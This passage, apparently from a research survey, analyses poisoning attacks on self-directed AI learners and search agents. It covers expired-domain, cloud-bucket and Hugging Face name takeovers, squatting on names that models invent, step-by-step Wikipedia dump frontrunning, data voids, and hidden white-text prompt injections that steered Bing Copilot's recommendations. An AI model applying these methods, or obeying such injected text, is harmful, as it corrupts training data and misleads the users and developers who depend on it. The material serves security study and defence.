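Google added expired-domain abuse to its spam policies in March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as buying an expired domain name and repurposing it "primarily to manipulate Search rankings". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to Search Engine Roundtable (2024), Google began enforcing the rule that week, both automatically and through human reviewers. By the end of May, it had also added the category to its public form for reporting spam, according to TheDomains' *Google adds Expired Domains Abuse to their report spam tools* (2024).

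Google's policy makes it harder to profit from filling an old domain with junk, but it is less suited to stopping a poisoning attack. It allows people to use an old domain for a new, original site that puts readers first, according to a passage DNAAS quotes in *Google March 2024 Update*, on a domain traders' forum. An attacker who publishes fifty good pages and one false one might look like such an owner. Enforcement can also come late. Google didn't remove *The Hairpin* from its results until months after the sale. The penalty applies only in Google's own results, so it doesn't protect a learner that uses another search engine, follows links or returns to addresses it has stored.

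### When no list names the domain

Someone attacking a self-directed learner has no public index to consult, so they have to find a domain that the learner is likely to reach. The links and rank that come with an old name can make the learner more likely to reach it.

Suppose a beekeeping association closes and lets its domain lapse. Hundreds of hobbyists' sites and a university's page on bee diseases still link to it. Someone who wants models to give bad advice about a pesticide buys the domain, puts back most of the old articles and changes one. A learner gathering data on beekeeping could then find the altered article through a search engine, which might rank it highly because of the old links, or through the link on the university's page. The learner might also have stored the address in an earlier round, or have the association on its approved list.

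The attacker needs to know only the learner's general subject, because a site that many pages link to can appear in the results for many different searches. The attacker can also choose the article's wording, which isn't possible with the captions in an index dataset. A system like ALAS, which prefers recent material, might be especially likely to select the altered article because it combines a new date with the site's old reputation. If the learner's provenance record contains only the address and the time of retrieval, it won't show that the site has a new owner.

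Carlini and colleagues' prices may not apply to this kind of attack. Their cheapest domains were those that happened to host many images, and few people compete for these. Domains with many good links attract professional buyers, as *The Hairpin* did, and probably cost more. The attack may also fail because the learner never visits the beekeeping site. No published study seems to have measured how often such learners visit domains that have changed owners.

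### Abandoned cloud storage

Names other than domains also become available again. Many organisations keep files in Amazon's S3 storage service, in containers called buckets. Each bucket has a unique name that forms part of its files' web addresses. After the owner deletes a bucket, another customer can register the same name, and all the old addresses then lead to the new owner's files.

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began looking for abandoned buckets that had belonged to governments, large companies and major software projects. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* (2025) describes how the company registered about 150 of them by typing in their names. The project cost just over $400, including storage and logging. In two months, the buckets received more than eight million requests, some from government and military networks, banks and universities. The requested files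 included software updates, ready-to-run programs and virtual machine images. A 2012 notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still directed readers to one of the buckets to download a security patch. CISA removed the link, and Amazon took over the buckets so that nobody else could register them.

These requests were mostly for software, and watchTowr did not look for training data. But people also store datasets in buckets, and a learner that follows an old link to one would have the same problem. An ownership check like Carlini and colleagues' would not help, because buckets have no public registration record with a purchase date. Schneier (2025), in *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, points out that developers can't fix the affected software through automatic updates, because the attacker controls the bucket that would have supplied them. A dataset's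 maintainers likewise couldn't publish a correction at the old address.

### Reused account names on model and dataset hosts

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Each model's full name consists of the name of the account that published it and the model's own name, and programs often load a model by its full name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account.

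Deleting a Hugging Face account can expose users to an attacker's models in two ways. If a developer deletes an account along with its models, programs that load those models stop working, so users have a chance to notice before an attacker re-creates the name. If the developer first transfers the models to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and few users have reason to update their code. When an attacker registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same model name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's version without any interruption.

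Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the machine. They also found thousands of public software projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google now scans for such models every day, but when the researchers published their findings in September 2025, they said the risk remained.

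Their tests used models and hidden code, not poisoned training data. Hugging Face also hosts datasets under account names, so the same attack would presumably work on datasets and could reach the post-training agents that Rank and colleagues tested. Specifying a version would protect these agents too, because a version's identifier depends on its contents, so an attacker who re-creates the account can't reuse it for different data. This only helps if the agent chose a good version.

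### Names that language models invent

Language models sometimes name things that don't exist, and an attacker can then create them. Researchers have studied this most closely for software packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public collections. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million packages the models named, 440,445, or about 20%, did not exist. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), the rate was nearly 22% for open models and 5% for commercial ones, and 43% of the invented names came up again when queries were repeated. An attacker can therefore ask a model the same question several times and register the names that recur.

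The problem persists, at least in small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the packages they named in Python code did not exist. Retrieval, which gives the model relevant reference material before it answers, reduced the rate to 11.5%. Some of the other methods tested made the problem worse.

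Models also invent web addresses. In *Phantom Squatting* (2026), Unit 42 asked two models 685,339 questions about the websites and online services of 913 brands. The models produced 2.1 million addresses, including about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered. In several cases, someone registered one of these domains and used it for an attack 18 to 51 days after Unit 42 had flagged it.

Unit 42 wrote its questions to exploit known weaknesses of language models, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer invented addresses. Its parent company also sells protection against malicious domains, which is another reason to treat the figures with caution. The timing doesn't prove that the attackers got the names from a model, because a person could easily think of the same plausible name. In a smaller test with everyday questions, the security company Netcraft asked a model where to log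 in to the websites of 50 brands. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that about two-thirds of the answers were correct, while 28% of the domains were unregistered, parked or inactive.

It can be hard to tell whether a model invented a malicious address or learned it. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found 2,029 malicious domains that four models from three companies all produced, and attributes this to malicious pages in the web data they all trained on. If this is right, scammers' pages already reach the training data of major models, whether or not the scammers intend it. But Unit 42 found that different models can also invent the same domain, and both models it tested came out before anyone had registered the malicious domains in its study. Agreement between models therefore isn't enough to determine how much malicious content they trained on.

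A self-directed learner is exposed to this attack when it writes an address or dataset name from memory instead of choosing from search results. The download fails harmlessly if nobody has registered the name, but if an attacker has, the learner gets the attacker's content and may have no genuine source to compare it with. None of these studies tested how often models invent dataset names.

The risk may be greatest for obscure subjects. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that credit unions and regional banks fared worse in its test than global companies, and suggests that models invent more addresses for smaller organisations, which appear less often in training data. A system that tries to fill gaps in its knowledge would spend much of its time on such subjects, where it is least able to recognise a wrong address.

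## Frontrunning poisoning: editing a source just before it is copied

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, an attacker who edits a site that is open to everyone may have only a few minutes before a moderator undoes the change. Frontrunning poisoning is an attack for this situation. The attacker changes a source briefly, just before someone copies it for training, and the copy keeps what moderators later remove. (In finance, frontrunning means trading ahead of an order that one knows is coming.)

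Suppose a snapshot's maker copies page i at time t_i, and moderators take time Δ to find and undo a bad edit. Carlini and colleagues point out that an edit reaches the snapshot if the attacker makes it between t_i − Δ and t_i. Unlike in split-view poisoning, the attacker doesn't need to control the page after that.

### Why Wikipedia is a natural target

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but earlier research found that editors often undo vandalism within a few minutes, so an attacker who edits at a random time will usually fail. However, Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site for training data and instead offers them regular snapshots, called dumps. The developers of the language model BERT, for example, told others to download the latest dump. An attacker therefore needs to know only when Wikipedia will take a snapshot, not when developers will download it.

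When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, the English dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Wikipedia's software sorted the articles by ID number, divided them into blocks, and ran several programs in parallel, each copying one block in ascending ID order. Two articles could be copied many hours apart, so an attacker had to predict the time for each article separately.

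### Predicting when the dump reaches an article

The dumps don't record when the software copied each article. Carlini and colleagues worked it out from other public information:

1. **Find the possible times in the previous dump.** Wikipedia publishes the exact time of every edit. If the dump includes an article's 09:00 edit but not its 15:00 edit, the software copied the article between those times. For many articles, this gap is several days long.
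2. **Narrow the gap using neighbouring articles.** Within a block, the software copies articles in order of ID. If the dump includes a 10:40 edit to one article, the software must have copied every later article in that block after 10:40. In the same way, an edit that the dump missed on a later article sets a latest possible time for the earlier ones.
3. **Fit a straight line.** Each program works at a nearly constant pace, so a line through the narrowed gaps gives an estimated time for each article. On average, the estimate was 27 minutes from the further end of the gap, which is the largest error it could have had.
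4. **Apply the result to the next dump.** Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, publishes live progress reports, so the attacker knows when a dump starts. If T is that start time, and s_i is how long after the start the previous dump reached article i, then the predicted time is p_i = T + s_i.

Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the times the team later estimated from the new dump. They tended to be slightly late because the copying became a little faster from one dump to the next. The team added the two errors of roughly 30 minutes and concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within about an hour of the copying.

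### How long a bad edit lasts

To estimate how long harmful edits last, Carlini and colleagues took all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and searched the editors' comments for phrases commonly used when undoing an earlier edit. They then measured the time between each of these reversions and the edit just before it. Making harmful edits and timing their removal would have been the most accurate method, but they considered this unethical and edited nothing themselves.

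About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day. Roughly 35% took more than half an hour, and 32% more than an hour. So most bad edits that survive the first half hour also survive the second, which helps an attacker who can't predict to the minute when the source will be copied.

The method can both underestimate and overestimate how long bad edits last. The measured time is too short if the bad edit was an older one, and bad edits that nobody noticed don't appear. The phrases probably also match ordinary disagreements between editors, which may take longer to settle than obvious vandalism. Editors would presumably remove a crude insertion in a popular article faster than these figures suggest, and a plausible wrong number in a neglected article more slowly.

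### The share of edits that reach the dump

An edit can fail in two ways. If the attacker makes it too late, the software has already copied the article. If the attacker makes it too early, editors undo it before the software gets there. The attacker therefore shifts every edit by the same amount, a, from the predicted time, and a negative a means editing earlier. In slightly simplified notation, Carlini and colleagues estimate the share of edits that reach the dump as

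A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ_i (1 − R_i) · (1 − L_i)

where D is the set of articles and |D| is their number. For each article, low_i and high_i are the earliest and latest times at which the software could have copied it, according to the edit records. R_i is the probability that editors undo the edit between p_i + a and high_i. L_i is 1 if the attacker edits after low_i, and 0 otherwise.

Uncertainty about the exact copying time makes the attack harder, because the edit has to be in place by the earliest possible time and remain until the latest.

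In a hypothetical example, the previous dump reached an article 9 hours and 20 minutes after starting. The next dump starts at 02:00, so p_i is 11:20. After that dump, the edit records show that the software copied the article between 10:50 and 11:30. The table gives this article's contribution to the sum for three choices of a, using the reversion times above.

| Shift a | Time of the edit | In place by 10:50? | Time it must last, until 11:30 | Contribution |
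|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11:20 | No | 10 minutes | 0 |
| −50 minutes | 10:30 | Yes | 1 hour | 0.32 |
| −23 hours 50 minutes | 11:30 the day before | Yes | 24 hours | 0.10 |

The edit at 11:20 might have succeeded if the software copied the article at 11:25, but it counts as a failure under the formula. The edit at 10:30 is certainly early enough and has about a one in three chance of lasting. An edit made a day ahead is also early enough, but editors have much more time to notice it.

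### Results for English and other languages

Carlini and colleagues calculated A(a) for a range of shifts, and the best shift gave 6.5%. If an attacker had used it to edit every English article once, about one edit in fifteen would have reached the dump. An edit made at a random moment would have had roughly a 0.7% chance, given the paper's average of 2.5 hours before editors undo an edit and about 15 days between dumps.

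An attacker could not make millions of edits in a day without being stopped. The team notes that Wikipedia limits how fast an account can edit and bans abusers' network addresses, so the real share of poisoned articles would be much lower. The team also chose the best shift after seeing the results, although an attacker could probably estimate it from older dumps.

For an attacker who cares about one subject, it is more useful to treat 6.5% as the chance that each attempt succeeds. If the attacker made one edit to each of ten articles and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one edit reached the dump would be about 49%. The attempts may not be independent, since an editor who catches one bad edit can check what else the same account has changed. But the formula assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker could repeat an edit after someone undoes it.

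The 6.5% figure is lower than the published reversion times suggest. In the example, even an edit made a day early had a 10% chance, and this should hold for nearly every article, because predictions are rarely off by close to a day. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the published figures, but the team may have tried only a narrow range of shifts. They describe the estimate as conservative, and it is probably best treated as a rough lower figure for a single attempt, before accounting for any limits or bans. If the reversion times are right, an attacker who knows only the date of the dump already has much of the advantage.

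The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages from Wiki-40B, a multilingual training dataset. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 languages were easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their copying times are easier to predict. But where edits are rare, the gap between low_i and high_i stays wide and the formula gives a very low estimate. This happened with Slovak and Slovenian, so their low estimates don't mean they are safe.

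Smaller languages also have less clean text to dilute the attack. Multilingual BERT was trained only on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example for CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl. One megabyte of planted text that passed the dataset's filters would make up about 0.0012% of the English portion but 9.1% of the portion in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya.

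### What an edit in the dump can do

English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of BERT's training words, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much larger dataset. In Dolma 3, a recent training set, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Even if 6.5% of those articles contained planted text, the altered articles would make up only about 0.004% of all documents. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, so its influence may be larger than its share of documents suggests.

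The edits also spread to datasets built from the monthly dumps, such as DBpedia, a large database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a user who searches DBpedia for politicians who were gang members. One well-timed edit could add an innocent person to the results, possibly for months, because such databases update even less often than the dumps.

There is some direct evidence that a small number of Wikipedia edits can affect a model, though the edits studied weren't short-lived. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by volunteers who add sourced information about animal welfare to articles on companies, politicians and similar subjects. They trained one small language model on 118 of the added passages and another on 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. The first model predicted text about animal welfare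 better, with 32% lower perplexity (8.4 against 12.4).

This is weak evidence about large training sets, because this training used only the edited passages, whereas a developer would mix them with billions of other documents. The unrelated passages weren't about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot tells its users. Gnauck belongs to the group whose edits they studied.

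The volunteers' edits followed Wikipedia's rules. An attacker who can write a misleading passage that editors accept doesn't need to time the edit, because the passage will be in every later dump. Frontrunning is more useful for claims that editors would reject as soon as they saw them.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

Carlini and colleagues told researchers at Wikimedia about the problem before publishing, and the researchers acknowledged it. The dump procedure has since changed, apparently for other reasons. On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish files from a new system and stop the mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page in Wikimedia's public task tracker. The page describes the new files as more stable and doesn't mention poisoning. The run due on 20 January never started.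 A reply to The Anome's *SQL metadata files problem*, on the same tracker, confirms that Wikimedia now also produces its database tables only on the 1st of the month. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page directs users to the new files and calls the old text dumps deprecated.

The old system still exists, however, and Wikimedia's developers said they had no plan to remove its file of current articles, which is probably the most useful one for training language models. If the old software still copies articles in order of ID, the attack should work much as before, with one opportunity a month instead of two. Predictions of when an article will be copied might be slightly worse, because the previous dump is older and the pace of copying has had more time to change.

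According to *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, an early planning page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the new system records each page change in a set of tables as it happens and writes the files from these tables, with a delay of at most two days. A prediction based on article IDs probably wouldn't work here. But if the files show every article as it stood at one cut-off time, the attacker would have to predict only that time, which could make the attack easier. The attack would become harder if the files also included corrections that editors made during the delay. Nobody seems to have repeated the timing analysis on the new files. Neither change amounts to the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed, which were to copy articles in random order or to hold each copy back while editors review it.

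### When a self-directed learner's timing is predictable

A self-directed learner that downloads a Wikipedia dump also downloads any malicious edits the dump captured, so the estimates above apply to that part of its data. It fetches other pages on its own schedule, and no published study has tested frontrunning against such a system. The analysis below is therefore inferred from how these systems and their sources work.

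None of the self-directed learners described earlier has a public schedule. Internet Explorer draws its search terms at random, ALAS starts a new round when the last one ends, and the agents in PostTrainBench start when someone launches them. If an attacker knows only that the learner will fetch a page at some random moment in a given week, an edit that lasts an hour has about a 0.6% chance of being live when the learner fetches the page, or about 4% if the attacker knows the day.

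A commercial learner might well be more regular, since its operator could update it every night when computing is cheap, or announce monthly releases. An attacker who owns a page that the learner reads could also work out the learner's schedule from its visits and use it to guess when the learner will read a public wiki on the same subject.

Carlini and colleagues logged the requests made to domains they had purchased. Most downloaders followed the order of the dataset's index, so someone watching could tell roughly how far each download had got, but some users paused for hours and continued from another network address. Common Crawl runs roughly monthly, but a single domain received more than 90% of the requests that the team found in Common Crawl's records for its domains, while some others saw little traffic over about three years. The domains answered with errors, which may have made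 the crawler less likely to return.

Timing matters on such crawls only for pages that somebody moderates, such as wikis and forums, because an attacker who owns a page can leave the planted text up until the crawler comes.

A learner can also subscribe to a feed of edits, in which case the attacker doesn't need to predict when a page will be copied. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, sells daily snapshots, provides free monthly ones, and offers a stream of every change as it happens. A learner that reads this stream receives a bad edit almost immediately, whenever the attacker makes it, and receives the correction when an editor undoes the edit.

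If the learner only stores the text, the correction replaces the bad version and no harm is done. If it has already trained on the bad version, the correction becomes one more training example and may not cancel the effect. Based on the reversion times above, waiting a day before training would avoid about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo. The learner would also learn everything a day late, which its operator may not accept if the feed is meant to keep it current.

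### Provoking a visit

An attacker who can't predict when a learner will visit may be able to trigger a visit. A system like ALAS prioritises recent material, and a learner that looks for gaps in its knowledge or disagreement between sources may start searching after a new event. The attacker can wait for a suitable event, such as a product recall, or create one by starting a rumour.

Suppose a learner keeps a coding assistant up to date on a small open-source project. The attacker posts in several forums that the next version removes a popular function, and edits the project's public wiki to recommend an unsafe replacement. The learner finds the posts, searches for the new version and trains on the wiki page two hours later. The maintainers correct the page that evening. The attack works even if the attacker doesn't know the learner's schedule, as long as the learner copies the page before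 the maintainers correct it. This is easier soon after an event because few reliable pages about it exist yet.

The same event can also attract people who fix the page. Dozens of editors may be watching a famous subject within minutes, so they might remove a false claim sooner than usual. A false claim about an obscure subject could last for days, but the learner may never detect the event. The attack seems most likely to work on subjects that the learner monitors closely but few people do.

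The nearest historical case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats Tay as a case of data poisoning and reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. Tay shows how quickly outsiders can influence a system that adapts to live input. But the trolls wrote to it directly, so the case provides little evidence about whether an attacker could draw a learner to a particular page at a particular time.

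There is better evidence that web content can outlast its source. Seiden and colleagues found chatbots still repeating details from search engines' copies of sites that had gone offline. A learner that reads such copies could therefore find a bad edit after it has been removed from the live page. But those sites had been online for two months, so the result doesn't show how often a search engine would copy an edit that lasts an hour.

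Once a learner has collected a bad edit, fetching the page again will usually give it the corrected text. A learner that instead retrains on its stored copy will repeat the false claim each time. For the water-filter learner in the split-view example, a stored copy was safer because the attacker changed the page after the first visit. The safer choice therefore depends on whether the attacker changed the page before or after that visit, which can't be determined from a single copy.

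## Steering which sources the learner chooses

All the attacks described so far fail if the learner never collects the attacker's page. To find training data, a self-directed learner writes a query, a search engine returns some pages, and the learner decides which of those to trust. An attacker can try to influence all three steps.

Researchers have mostly studied the third decision, using search agents, which are language models that look things up on the web while answering a question but don't train on what they read. Many of the experiments also skip the first two decisions, because the researchers themselves put a page among the search results or gave the system the page's address.

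### Influencing the query

An AI system often rewrites a question before sending it to a search engine. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design in which one model splits the user's question into simpler queries, a search engine finds sources, and another model writes the answer. Deep research systems also read the results, look for gaps and write more queries.

A page that the system reads can affect what it searches for next, so an attacker can use one page to lead it to others. Suppose a page on beekeeping mentions an invented bee disease by name. A learner that follows up unfamiliar terms will search for that name, and only the attacker's pages will contain it.

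Internet Explorer rates each concept by the average score of its ten best images and searches more often for concepts with higher ratings. If an attacker got ten images into a concept's results, all scoring higher than any genuine image, those images alone would determine the rating. One such image would raise the rating by a tenth of the difference between its score and the score of the image it displaced from the top ten.

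Little research seems to address this kind of steering. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and divided an agent's work into eight stages. Published attacks least often target the reflection stage, where an agent evaluates its own output before the next cycle, so this stage is the closest equivalent to a learner deciding what to look for next. The scarcity of published attacks doesn't mean that the stage is safe.

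### Getting into the search results

People manipulated search rankings long before AI agents used search engines. Site owners repeat likely search terms or create networks of sites that link to one another, although search engines prohibit both practices when taken too far. Someone who buys an expired domain may inherit its good ranking. For popular queries, an attacker has to compete with people who manipulate rankings for a living.

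Low-quality pages rank well even when nobody is targeting AI systems. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled 8,933 top-ranked results for queries like those users make, and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar sites. They also put 1,000 health questions to an agent with and without web search. Search changed the agent's yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

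A page that a language model is likely to use won't necessarily rank well in a search engine. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier simulation, SAGEO Arena, which included the search stage. In that simulation, some rewritten pages did better once they reached the answering model, but lost that advantage because the search stage ranked them lower. Experiments that start with the page already in the results can't detect this problem.

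### Data voids

An attacker can avoid most of the competition by choosing a data void, a search query for which few reliable pages exist. The search engine still returns the best pages it can find, even if all of them are poor. Data voids can form around new events, obscure subjects, invented names, and unusual wordings that only believers in a false claim would use.

Suppose a learner reads the first five results for each query. For a query about the symptoms of diabetes, thousands of reliable pages could fill those five places. But a query about the side effects of a product that went on sale last week may return only two genuine pages, so an attacker who publishes three more will supply most of what the learner reads. A rule that accepts the claim found in most sources would then favour the attacker.

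In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated this with a harmless claim. He wrote on his own website that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, according to Punto Informatico's Italian article *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The chatbots sometimes warned that the post might be a joke, so Germain added a line denying this, and they accepted the denial.

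Germain spent about 20 minutes on his post about a contest that didn't exist, according to *AI-чатботы легко обмануть*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал. Nobody else had written about the contest, so his claim had no competition. The test therefore provides little evidence of how easily a single post could change what a chatbot repeats on a well-covered subject. Google later changed its spam policy to prohibit attempts to manipulate AI answers, but researchers were still able to plant other invented facts.

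A data void can also exist within a famous subject. A Reddit community that tries to mislead AI systems posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this when users asked whether he was dead, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The web contains a lot of material about Trump, but few reliable pages have reason to state that a living person is alive. One of the posts gave the vice president's age as 205, so the summary can't have involved much checking. The community had 46,000 followers, and many accounts posting the same claim can look like agreement among sources.

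It is less clear how well this works on a large scale. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited leading chatbots and concluded that they often repeated the network's false claims. A 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review found far fewer repetitions and attributed them mainly to data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover.

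The choice of questions explains at least part of the difference. NewsGuard started from specific false claims that the network had spread, and some of its prompts presented a claim as fact or asked for help promoting it. Such prompts can show how a chatbot fails under pressure, but they are a poor measure of how often ordinary users get a false answer. The rate for a self-directed learner would similarly depend on its queries. A learner that asked neutral questions about well-covered events would rarely need the network's pages, whereas one that searched for the exact wording of a false claim might find few other sources.

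### Early experiments on what models prefer

An attacker whose page appears in the search results still needs the model to use it. Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to help honest site owners get more attention from AI search engines, but their findings are just as useful to an attacker. They collected 10,000 queries and the top five Google results for each, and used 1,000 for testing. For each test query, they picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and gave all five pages to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations.

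The main measure was a page's share of the answer, based on the number of words in sentences that cited the page. Later sentences counted for less, using a factor of e^(−pos/n), where pos is the sentence's position and n the number of sentences. The shares of all cited pages were then scaled to add up to 100%. If all five pages contributed equally, each would have 20%.

| Change to the page | Share of the answer | Relative change |
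|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | |
| Added quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% | +28% |
| Added citations | 24.6% | +27% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Repeated search terms | 17.7% | −8% |

Repeating search terms, an old way to influence search engines, did not help with the model. Adding quotations also worked on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where it raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

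When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth more than doubled its share, while the top page lost 30% of its share. So an attacker whose page barely makes it into the results may still have a good chance of influencing the answer.

The extra statistics don't have to be true. Kong and colleagues later used the same rewriting method on descriptions of 80 invented products. The method's instructions allow hypothetical data, and an automatic checker flagged all 80 descriptions for numbers that the product specifications didn't support.

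In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models weigh relevance above signs of credibility when sources contradict each other. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr write in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) that models often favour text that closely matches the request in wording or meaning. These findings are compatible with the benefit of adding quotations and citations, because Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of an answer cited a page, and a model can cite one page at length while agreeing with another.

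Nestaas and colleagues tested attacks on commercial AI search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets, then asked the search engines to find and recommend something from those pages. Some pages contained a prompt injection, which is text that a model may treat as an instruction, in tiny white type so that human visitors wouldn't see it.

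With the injection, Bing recommended the attacker's camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. When the invented camera competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon, the injection raised its recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. A page could also promote a different page and suppress its rivals, although this worked in at most 25% of attempts on Bing. When it did work, Bing's answer left out the page containing the injection 80% of the time.

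The researchers named their own website in most of the requests, because their pages would not have ranked in an ordinary search. In one test they didn't name a website, and instead put a claim about their research group in a footnote on its GitHub page, which already ranked well for searches on the group. The footnote affected both search engines, and they often didn't cite the group's main website even though it was the top result.

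### Tests of newer search agents

The models in those experiments are now old, but *SafeSearch* covers 17 later ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dong and colleagues wrote 300 test cases with a language model's help, divided equally among misinformation, biased content, advertising, harmful advice and prompt injection. Each case has an innocent question and one unreliable page, which they placed after five genuine search results. Another model then judged whether the agent's answer had the intended harmful effect.

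The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, against GPT-4.1-mini when it received search results automatically. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could run its own searches, and to 57.4% in a deep research system. The lowest rate was 4.6%, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally less vulnerable than others.

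These rates come only from cases in which the false page had already misled a small baseline model, Qwen3-8B. The team selected cases this way so that an impossible attack wouldn't count as evidence of safety. The average case is therefore harder for the agents than a random one, and the rates don't show how often an arbitrary false page would succeed. The team considers its setup conservative, partly because the planted page came last. However, Nestaas and colleagues had found that a page could most easily promote another on Bing when the promoting page was last in the results.

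Misinformation was the most successful category overall, and prompt injection was among the least successful. GPT-5 with its own searches resisted every injection, but not all of the other attacks. Developers have evidently made progress in stopping models from obeying hidden instructions, but poisoning attacks can work without such instructions.

Attacks succeeded less often when the model had to search more. About 74% succeeded when GPT-4.1-mini decided for itself when to stop searching. The rate fell to 50%, 44% and 37% when it had to run three, six and nine searches, respectively. But the planted page appeared only in the first search, so later searches added only genuine pages. In a data void, later searches would probably find more of the attacker's pages and so help less.

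Dong and colleagues also tested two simple defences. Warning the agent about unreliable websites made little difference. Having GPT-4.1-mini remove suspicious results first cut the attack's success rate roughly in half, although it caught only 44.2% of the planted pages. Little had been done to make most of the caught pages look reliable, so a more careful attacker would probably do better. The same model could often recognise an unreliable page when asked to look for one, but still relied on such pages when answering questions.

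### Attacks that adapt to the agent

The pages in *SafeSearch* stay the same whichever agent reads them, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested an attacker that learns from its failures. In their method, CREO, a language model compares successful and failed attempts and revises its strategies for writing forged pages. They tested it on five models: Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1. They used 100 test questions from each of three public collections, in which each answer requires combining several facts. All searches took place in a closed copy of the web.

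The team counted two kinds of success: the agent accepted the forged page as evidence, or it noticed that the sources conflicted and gave up without answering. The table averages the published results over all 15 combinations of model and question set, measured before the defender had learned about the attacker's latest strategies. FactSwap and AuthChain are older methods that don't adapt. FactSwap replaces the key names or facts in genuine documents, while AuthChain writes a document specifically for the question.

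| Attack | Accepted the forged page | Gave up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 9% | 12% | 21% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 56% |
| CREO, first round | 27% | 48% | 75% |
| CREO, third round | 16% | 49% | 65% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the totals, on which CREO does best. The first column matters more for poisoning, because a learner that accepts a forged page may train on a false claim, whereas one that gives up only loses a chance to learn something true. By this measure, the older AuthChain attack was about twice as effective as CREO was in its first round.

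Two common filters barely helped because the forged pages were fluent and coherent. One looked for suspicious keywords, and the other for text with unusually high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. RobustRAG, a defence that examines sources separately before combining the results, did somewhat better.

The best defence was to tell the agent which strategies the attacker was using. On the HotpotQA question set, this reduced CREO's total first-round success rate from 69% to 16% for GLM-5.1, but only from 71% to 60% for the weaker Qwen-Turbo. A real defender would rarely have this information. The attacker also knew each question in advance and could study the agent's reasoning after each attempt, advantages that someone attacking a self-directed learner would normally lack.

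### Current products on the live web

Kong and colleagues tested whether rewriting still works on current AI search products. They published pages for 80 invented brands, each with six versions of the same product. The versions had identical specifications and almost identical prices, but five had descriptions and reviews rewritten by different methods. They gave the page addresses to ChatGPT running GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok in its Expert mode and asked each to rank the six versions.

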